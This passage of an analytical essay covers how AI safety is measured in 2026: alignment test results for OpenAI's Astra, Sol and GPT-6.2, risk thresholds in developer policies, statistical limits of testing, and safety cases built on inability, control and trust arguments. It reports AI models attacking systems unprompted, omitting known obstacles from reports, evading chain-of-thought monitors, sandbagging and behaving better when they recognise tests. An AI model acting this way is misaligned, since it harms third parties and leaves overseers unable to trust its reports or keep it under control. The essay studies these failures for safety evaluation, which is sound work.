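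Both sets of results can be right because they concern different situations. Suppose users give each model 99,900 tasks like OpenAI's office tests and 100 like AISI's cyber challenges. If the test rates carried over, using OpenAI's figures without the confirmation policy, Sol would cause about 18,800 misaligned outcomes in the office tasks and six attacks, while Astra would cause about 3,400 misaligned outcomes and 29 attacks. Astra would look far better on average, but it would do more harm overall if one attack did more than about 670 times as much harm as a typical office failure. Both tests use deliberately difficult situations, so their rates would not carry over like this, but the example shows how an average can improve while the worst outcomes become more common.

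Greater ability may also explain part of the rise in attacks. If Sol attempted an attack in 40% of runs and completed 16% of its attempts, it would complete an attack in about 6% of runs. If Astra attempted one in 32% of runs but completed 91% of its attempts, it would complete an attack in about 29% of runs. A more capable model can therefore get a worse safety score even if it is less inclined to misbehave. Ren and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which capability makes a model look safer.

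The instructions also made a large difference. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra's attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. Astra did well on OpenAI's tests of how models respond to warnings and refused permissions, which also involve an explicit barrier. It seems to have become much better at respecting a limit once someone states it.

This explanation isn't complete, because Astra also did well on one test with an unstated limit. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra on similar decoys. Even so, a perfect score on two planted systems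 did not predict how Astra would behave when the target was a public software project.

Evaluation awareness could distort both sets of results. Astra may have behaved well in OpenAI's tests because it recognised them as tests, or attacked in AISI's tests because it thought no real person could be hurt. AISI is still investigating the second possibility.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's. Astra probably behaves better than Sol in ordinary office work and obeys explicit limits more reliably. But it may be more dangerous in difficult cyber work when the limits are unclear, and it is harder to monitor. Combining these results into a single alignment score would require judging how much each kind of failure matters.

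### GPT-6.2 Astra

By mid-November, OpenAI had a more capable successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost on both.

Its alignment did not improve in the same way. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, both GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI also found that they were easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

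These alignment tests measure something other than capability, since capability rose and most of the scores did not. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. Lower prices strengthen his point, because if customers run three times as many tasks at the same failure rate, there will be three times as many failures. Leaving obstacles out of reports is a particularly unhelpful change because it makes the remaining failures harder to notice.

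### Papers, money, staff, grades and incidents

Some measures describe the whole field instead of individual models. A count of safety papers, for example, shows how much work researchers label as safety. Ren and colleagues say that research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher often gets that label even if it would otherwise be considered ordinary capability research.

More papers also don't necessarily mean more reliable knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of rigour. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Ten papers is a small sample, and Navaie alone assessed them. A new paper also can't cite a replication that nobody has had time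 to do. The result shows that independent checking seldom comes before publication, though it may sometimes follow.

Funding measures effort, and a large grant may pay for computing power without producing any result that a developer can use. Applicants can also describe capability research as safety research to attract grants.

Staff numbers are harder to inflate with a few words in an application, but they depend on who counts as safety staff. Arb Research's estimate of less than 5% at each of five large developers covers safety teams, so it may miss engineers on other teams who secure the models or train them to behave well. The share can also mislead when a company grows. If a company expands from 1,000 employees to 5,000 and its safety team grows from 40 to 150, the team's share falls from 4% to 3% even though it has almost four times as many people.

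Safety grades for AI companies, such as those in the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, rely heavily on what the companies publish or tell the graders. The grades are useful for comparing commitments and openness. But a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already had, and a company that discloses an embarrassing test result may look worse than one that never ran the test.

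Incident counts come closer to measuring harm. Stanford University's AI Index counts 233 reported AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. But if people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell by about 22%. Journalists may also have become quicker to report incidents, while failures inside companies can stay secret. The count also ignores severity, giving a faked photograph the same weight as an attack by 700 agents.

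None of these measures shows whether research made AI safer. Incident counts would be the most useful if investigators recorded each incident's severity, how much people used the system, and whether an existing safeguard could have prevented it. Researchers could then separate failures that require new knowledge from those that companies could prevent by applying what they already know.

### A proposed code for safety research

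Navaie proposes eight principles for alignment research, called the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Navaie argues that mainstream AI research mostly examines what a system can do and how well it does on average, whereas safety research has to show what a system will not do, even in the worst case. A paper that reports 99.9% success should therefore concentrate on the 0.1% of cases where the system fails.

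The code would change how researchers document a claim and who checks it. It responds to five problems in current practice: too much attention to average performance, too little openness, a lack of independent checks, superficial treatment of uncertainty, and weak incentives for rigour. One principle requires independent verification, and another asks researchers to keep a structured record of what they don't know and to quantify the remaining risk.

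If OpenAI applied these ideas to Astra's 3.4%, it might publish details of the failures behind the figure, let an outside team repeat the test, and estimate how much the result could change in real use. Full disclosure could help attackers or expose trade secrets, so the code has four levels of disclosure. It also includes measures to stop researchers from meeting the requirements without serving their purpose.

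The evidence so far shows that people can apply the code, but not that it makes research more reliable. In a trial on eight published papers, scoring agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The papers scored close to zero on the principle about recording uncertainty, even though alignment papers usually discuss their limitations.

Getting laboratories to adopt the code may be the harder problem. A laboratory that is the only one to follow it will publish more slowly and reveal more of its failures than its competitors. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem for institutions to solve. A funder or conference that required outside checks from everyone would remove much of the disadvantage. The code is meant only to make safety claims easier to inspect and challenge, and does not certify any system as safe.

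### Signs of how difficult alignment is

Progress is hard to judge without some idea of how much work remains. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic has said making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. The paper considers how the US government might run a single AGI project, and recommends that the project keep estimating the difficulty and be prepared to stop if it is not on track.

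Persistent trouble with reward hacking, deception and jailbreaks would suggest that alignment is hard, while methods that reduce these problems and keep working as models grow would suggest that it is easier. The trend across model sizes matters more than any single success. A method that prevents 90% of reward hacking in a small model, 70% in a medium one and 40% in a large one will probably work even less well in larger models. One that prevents 60% at all three sizes gives more reason for confidence, even though it does worse on the small and medium models.

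The results from 2026 are mixed by this standard. Astra resisted attacks better than Sol. In Gray Swan's tests, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. Astra also reported more honestly on coding work. But GPT-6.2 Astra did somewhat worse on jailbreaks and honest reporting as capability rose, which suggests that at least some of the fixes need to be renewed for each model.

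These indicators cover only failures that researchers can detect. If a model learned to hide its deception, the measured rate of deception would fall, and alignment would appear easier even though it had become harder. A developer would therefore also need to track how well its detection methods find planted failures.

Fixing visible problems can also increase the harm from hidden ones. Suppose the refund agent makes an obvious mistake on 5% of errands and a mistake that nobody notices on 0.1%. Because of the obvious mistakes, customers trust it with only 10,000 errands a month, so it makes 10 hidden mistakes. The developer then cuts the rate of obvious mistakes to 0.5%, and customers start giving it a million errands a month. The agent now makes 1,000 hidden mistakes a month, although the rate is still 0.1%.

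Visible faults are still worth fixing, since they hurt people too. Fixing them may also reduce hidden failures if the two share a cause, as they may when a model that learns to cheat at programming becomes willing to sabotage other work. But Astra shows that the worry is realistic. Its better alignment scores outweighed its reduced monitorability in OpenAI's decision to release it, and within a month it was running the dots.

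## Risk thresholds and how much testing they demand

OpenAI weighed Astra's better alignment scores against its reduced monitorability when both results were in and a product was waiting for release. Thresholds are supposed to settle part of such a decision earlier, before anyone knows how much a developer would lose by delaying.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. The refund agent might cross one if it could forge a customer's approval well enough to fool a store. A risk threshold, in the strict sense, concerns how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The developer might decide that no more than one customer in 100,000 may lose over $100 a year because of the agent. An agent that could forge approvals but almost never does would cross only the capability threshold. An agent that can't forge them might still cross the risk threshold by carelessly cancelling warranties.

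### Why developers mostly set limits on capability

A developer can test a model's abilities before release, but risk also depends on people the developer doesn't control. To estimate how many deaths a year a model might cause by helping someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to multiply three numbers: how many people would try, how much the model would raise each person's chance of success, and how many people a successful attack would kill. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

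METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found capability thresholds in nine. The European Union, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, similarly asks developers to define risk tiers by capability and lets them choose whether to add estimates of risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not set the other half of a risk threshold, a limit on how probable such harm may be. Google DeepMind's wording comes closer to a full risk threshold. One of its thresholds is reached when a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity,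 but the definition gives no figure for either.

### The levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. If the capability involves weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

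Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider making an exception to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Before it revised its policy, the company had ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium".

The Critical level was first seriously tested in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further measures, taken partly in response to the Hugging Face attack. The company had paused reinforcement learning for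 two weeks on models intended for release and had begun monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI released Astra in September and, by mid-November, a successor that it judges to be at the Critical level. The threshold caused delay and expense, but it didn't prevent the release of Critical models. OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were good enough for release.

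The framework is changing as models reach its upper levels. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, with additional risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. In August, the company was rewriting the original framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before release.

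Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the version that METR compared in December 2025, they cover misuse, automated machine learning research, and misalignment. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to protect the model's weights more tightly and add deployment safeguards. The policy also includes conditions for halting deployment and development.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

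Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, went further by committing the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, a change Semafor describes as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its binding promises about the industry-wide recommendations now depend on its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor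 will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Other commitments apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations. The company remains free to pause in other circumstances.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and asks why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't. The promise to delay when in the lead also has a practical weakness. Companies keep their strongest models private for months, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that it is ahead. Anthropic itself finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How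 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Those models brought Anthropic to its threshold for automated AI research. A developer crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, if the effective computing power behind its models normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means about 81-fold growth (9 × 9), because two years of progress happen in one.

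In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. METR then investigated for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so METR couldn't tell from this measurement whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

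Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* relays a Gizmodo report on Anthropic's filings before its stock market listing. In the filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching the threshold, and in the version of 10 November it treated the threshold as reached. Playtech attributes the change to a reassessment of risk, not necessarily to a new technical discovery.

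If the threshold is crossed, whether Anthropic has to delay depends on what its competitors are doing. Its plan for this level is to research better security, test Claude's alignment systematically, publish the findings with outside review, and log all critical development work so that AI can search the logs for threats. The plan also calls for an internal team that finds jailbreaks better than the public participants in Anthropic's reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this as completed in October. A framework on the pace of development is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

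OpenAI sets a higher threshold for the same danger. One of its two tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A company advancing three times as fast as before could have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

### What a run without failures proves

Developers can check limits on ordinary failures by counting them. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

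(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run of n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. An agent that handles 10,000 trial refunds without lying has shown only that it probably lies in fewer than three of every 10,000 refunds. At a million refunds a month, that still allows up to 300 lies a month.

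| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per week at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the last column is realistic for a popular product. Whether 1,000 failures a week is acceptable depends on how serious they are, since clumsy sentences would hardly matter but emptied bank accounts would.

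Even a good system can fail this test. If the limit is one failure in a million uses, a system that fails once in 10 million still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failure, to show that the system meets the limit.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue for AI systems. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 different errands 1,000 times each, and the agent always does the same thing on a given errand. The 3 million trials then provide only 3,000 independent pieces of evidence, so the bound is one in 1,000.

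The trials must also come from the same mix of situations as real use. If 1% of customers have bought something on an instalment plan and the trials include no such purchase, the agent could pass every trial and still fail with all of those customers. Running more trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

A low average failure rate does not rule out serious harm from an adversary, because a fraudster can reuse the one web page in a billion that hijacks the agent. Evaluation awareness, the agent's ability to recognise tests, can also make most of the trials worthless. If the agent recognises 97% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 90,000 of 3 million clean trials provide useful evidence, and the developer may not know which ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in a million to one in 30,000.

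Finally, the bound on the failure rate assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles. Each new version of the model also needs its own run of tests without a failure.

### The limits of testing, as engineers found them in 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Regulators expect each potentially catastrophic failure on a large passenger aircraft to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that nobody could demonstrate such a rate by running the software and counting failures. By the 3/n rule, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand computers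 in parallel.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, if their failures were independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and proving independence would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

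Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an assessor begins with no view about the failure rate, so that every rate seems equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m uses will also be free of failure is approximately:

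n / (n + m)

When the number of clean trials, m, equals the number of future uses, n, the chance of no failure is one half, so a system that has worked perfectly for a year has only an even chance of working perfectly for another. With 3 million clean trials and a billion uses a week, the chance of a week without failure is about 0.3%. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would need 19 billion clean trials.

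An assessor can start with a more favourable view of a system, perhaps because its design is simple or its makers have a good record. Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence helps, but is not enough to show that the system meets the most extreme requirements unless the assessor was already almost convinced that it did.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run short conversations quickly and in parallel, which makes a few million trials affordable. The obstacle is making those trials realistic. For agents that work all day, the number of trials becomes a problem again, since 3 million trials at $100 a task would cost $300 million.

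### Aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Regulators set aviation's figure by deciding how much harm was tolerable in total and dividing it among the causes. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 potentially catastrophic faults, so they divided that rate by 100. AI regulators could use the same method, but they would need a fairly complete list of causes, and every new ability of a frontier model can add to it.

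Regulators demand stricter software development methods as the possible harm grows, rather than asking manufacturers to prove the one-in-a-billion figure by testing. These methods include keeping records that connect every requirement with the code that fulfils it. This requirement is hard to apply to a neural network, which has no line of code for honesty that an inspector could connect with a requirement.

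Nuclear regulators also state how much harm is tolerable. Since 1986, the US goal has been that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of prompt death from other accidents. Engineers estimate the danger by multiplying the likelihoods of each event in a chain. If a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails one time in 1,000 when needed, both should fail together about once in 100,000 years.

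A developer could do the same for a model's training, its monitor and its sandbox, but the multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled backup generators and the equipment that distributed their power. An AI monitor built from a model similar to the one it watches could share its blind spots.

Medicine has no single threshold for acceptable risk. Regulators weigh a drug's harms against its benefits for a stated use, so they tolerate side effects in a cancer treatment that they would not accept in a vaccine for healthy babies. Trials can also miss rare harms. About 10,000 infants received RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, in trials before American regulators approved it in 1998. The manufacturer withdrew it the next year, after doctors linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. The main trial for each of its two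 successors enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

Medicine's practices transfer best of the three. A regulator could approve an AI system for one use, let the number of users grow in stages and require reports of harm throughout. The comparison is weakest for catastrophes. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so one flaw can appear everywhere on the same day, whereas patients react to a drug individually. The victims of an engineered pandemic also would not have consented to the risk, as patients do when they accept treatment.

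### Should the thresholds be numbers?

A developer that describes risk in words commits only to a wide range of probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60% would calculate a 2% chance of unmitigated harm. Another who takes them to mean 0.5% and 80% would calculate 0.1%. Both could agree with the report's wording even though their estimates differ by a factor of twenty. Verbal estimates also can't be added up, so nobody can use them to work out how much risk several developers create together.

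A numerical threshold makes it easier for outsiders to dispute a company's judgment about whether its models have crossed it. METR could argue that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold because the policy specified a doubling and explained what that meant. If the policy had mentioned only "significant acceleration", Anthropic could have interpreted the phrase as it liked.

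Critics of numerical thresholds reply that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A stated risk of one in 50,000 looks like a measurement but might be an average of guesses that differ by a factor of 1,000. Once a release depends on the figure, the staff who produce it will also feel pressure to choose favourable assumptions. This objection is convincing for engineered pandemics and loss of control, but much weaker for unapproved refunds, because the developer can count them.

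But the critics' objection applies to estimates of risk, not to limits on it. A limit is how much harm people will accept, and society can choose one without being able to measure the risk precisely, as the nuclear regulators did. Suppose a government decides that a model may carry no more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, and experts' estimates run from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. The limit lies inside that range, so the evidence can't show whether the model meets it. The government then has to decide whether the developer may proceed while the experts disagree. If it had been told only that the risk was "low", it wouldn't have seen that it had this decision to make.

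## Safety cases and who reviews them

When the evidence can't show whether a model stays within a limit, someone still has to decide whether its developer may proceed. A safety case sets out the developer's reasons so that other people can check and challenge them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

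Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to military aircraft, offshore energy, cars and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

A test report might record that the refund agent handled 10,000 trial refunds without lying. A safety case has to include an argument for why that result makes the agent safe for a customer, and a description of what could make the argument wrong.

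### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case starts with a top claim about a stated use. Suppose the developer wants the agent to file price-match requests of up to $500 at stores where the customer has already bought something. The top claim might be that no more than one customer in 100,000 will lose over $100 a year because of the agent when it is used this way.

The developer then breaks the top claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the doubts that could defeat it.

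| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | Research result still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the main ways a customer could lose money | Store policies, complaints, trial errands | Nobody listed a loss, such as a cancelled warranty | Alignment: a way to check that a specification covers what customers want |
| Customers refuse most harmful requests | Trials with real customers, inspection of the confirmation software | The agent describes the request falsely | Alignment: honesty about work that customers can't check |
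| The agent seldom drafts a harmful request | Thousands of trial errands | The agent recognises trials, or real purchases differ from those in the trials | Evaluation: accurate forecasts of how agents behave in use |
| A hijacked agent can't send money to a thief | Inspection of the software that limits payments | The software has a fault | None, since this is ordinary security engineering |
| Attackers can seldom make the agent file a request that hurts the customer | Attacks by testers who adapt | A new trick works at many stores at once | Robustness: resistance to attacks that nobody has tried |
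| A monitor stops most of the remaining harmful requests | Harmful requests planted by testers | The agent's false description also fools the monitor | Interpretability: a dependable internal sign of deception |

The developer also has to show that the sub-claims add up to the top claim. Suppose each customer sends the agent on ten errands a year, so the limit is about one harmful request per million errands. The agent drafts a harmful request on one errand in 1,000, customers refuse 90% of those, and the monitor stops 99% of the rest:

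1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The case just meets the limit. But suppose the agent describes its harmful requests as harmless. Customers would then approve all of them, and the monitor might miss half if it relies on the same descriptions. One errand in 2,000 would cause harm, 500 times the limit.

A doubt about the agent's honesty therefore defeats two sub-claims at once, even though each had its own evidence. More trials of the monitor with honestly described requests would not have revealed this shared dependence. The developer could have the monitor read the form sent to the store, which shows what the agent is actually requesting.

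### Inability, control and trust

Developers have three main ways to argue that a model won't cause a particular harm. Clymer and colleagues described them in 2024 in an early framework for AI safety cases, and researchers at AISI have since sketched examples of two of them.

An inability argument is that the model can't do the harm. The refund agent might be unable to forge an approval that would fool a store, even when testers give it good tools and many attempts. If testers have tried hard enough to get the model to do the harm, this is the simplest argument to defend, because it doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do.

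This argument also stops working once models become capable enough. A model may fail at forgery in 200 attempts while its successor succeeds in 60, and the argument then can't be used for the successor. Even before that, the developer has less and less margin for error in its tests, and a model that can recognise them may deliberately underperform. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

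In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm if nothing stopped it, and claims that the safeguards around it would prevent that harm. The argument doesn't depend on the model's good intentions, because testers can instruct the model to defeat the safeguards and count how often it succeeds. But if the model holds back in these tests, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. A more capable model may also find weaknesses that its predecessor missed, so the developer has to repeat the tests for each new model.

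A trust argument claims that the model won't cause the harm even when it has the ability and the opportunity. The developer needs evidence that the model will keep behaving well in situations nobody has tested. Of the three arguments, this one depends most on alignment research. The evidence can be misleading if the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

Most real cases combine the three. The refund agent might be unable to forge approvals, have no permission to pay strangers, and be honest enough for customers to rely on its descriptions. As models become more capable, developers can argue inability for fewer harms, so they have to depend more on control and trust. But tests provide much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted than that it can't do something.

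### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the method behind it. Their main complaint is that AI researchers start the case too late. In established industries, engineers start it when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired. In most work on frontier AI, researchers judge whether a finished model is safe to deploy, mainly by testing it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only part of the argument.

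For a frontier model, the case would have to include earlier decisions, such as whether to leave material about biological weapons in the training data. It might also include the developer's reasons for choosing a design that performs better but has a less readable chain of thought. A case for the refund agent would start before training, perhaps with the decision to give the agent some reward for admitting that it couldn't get a refund.

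The critique also finds weaknesses in individual arguments. One published example claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence without explaining how it supports the claim. Another work implies that a developer's organisational culture matters only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that it may matter more for highly capable ones, because nobody fully understands how they work.

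They warn that a badly made case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company already intended to do. As an alternative, they sketch a case whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers models that only appear to be aligned and models that help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every control. But the evidence comes from research on many different systems, so the sketch doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

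The complaint about timing is convincing, but the established methods still need reliable measurements. For example, Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the scheming that remained after OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training as "residual risk", the risk left after all reasonable precautions. But the trained models behaved well partly because they recognised the tests, so the developer would be accepting more risk than it realised.

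The usual rules for accepting risk are also hard to apply to catastrophic harm. British safety regulation requires operators to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop reducing it once the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to make the possible harm infinite. They think the British rule eases this difficulty, but it's hard to see how, because avoiding an infinite harm would justify almost any cost.

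### OpenAI's proposal and its staged reviews

OpenAI partly addressed the complaint about timing in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which extends the idea to training. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to safety cases, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

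The guidelines call for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, gives examples. People and AI agents should check training data for problems, and the programs that score a model should not see its chain of thought. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set limits beyond which work cannot proceed. They should also store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

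IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports OpenAI's proposal that several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the training run. The leaders in charge of training would be accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

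A veto for the head of safety would be a significant change, because under OpenAI's 2025 framework the company's leaders may reject the safeguards that its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends. But everyone with a veto under the new guidelines still works for OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) suggests giving the board and technical staff a veto as well. It also recommends recording an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, a developer with good safeguards might not notice that its models were becoming less trustworthy.

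The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. The reviews OpenAI described in November also cover employee use and public release, and they require different evidence at each stage. During research, OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation.

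Once employees start using a model for practical work, it may gain access to the internet, internal messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Control arguments therefore matter most at the beginning, and trust arguments become more important as the model gets wider access. This means that a safety case made for the laboratory can't be reused unchanged when employees start working with the model.

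OpenAI has also stopped work after a safeguard failed. When a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It has built a "control room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

The November account is less definite about who makes the final decision. OpenAI says it "may" review its judgements with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The account doesn't commit OpenAI to an outside review at every stage.

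### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, before it proposed these guidelines, but its reasons for the release are easier to assess as a safety case. OpenAI couldn't argue that Astra was incapable of cyberattacks, so it relied on control and trust. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) lists some of the safeguards, including monitoring of everything the model did and an alignment test that Astra had to pass before more employees could use it. OpenAI's main argument for trust was that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on alignment tests.

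Testers had already raised serious doubts about both arguments. Apollo Research put little weight on its own favourable results, AISI had seen Astra launch attacks unprompted, and OpenAI had found the model better than its predecessor at evading some monitors.

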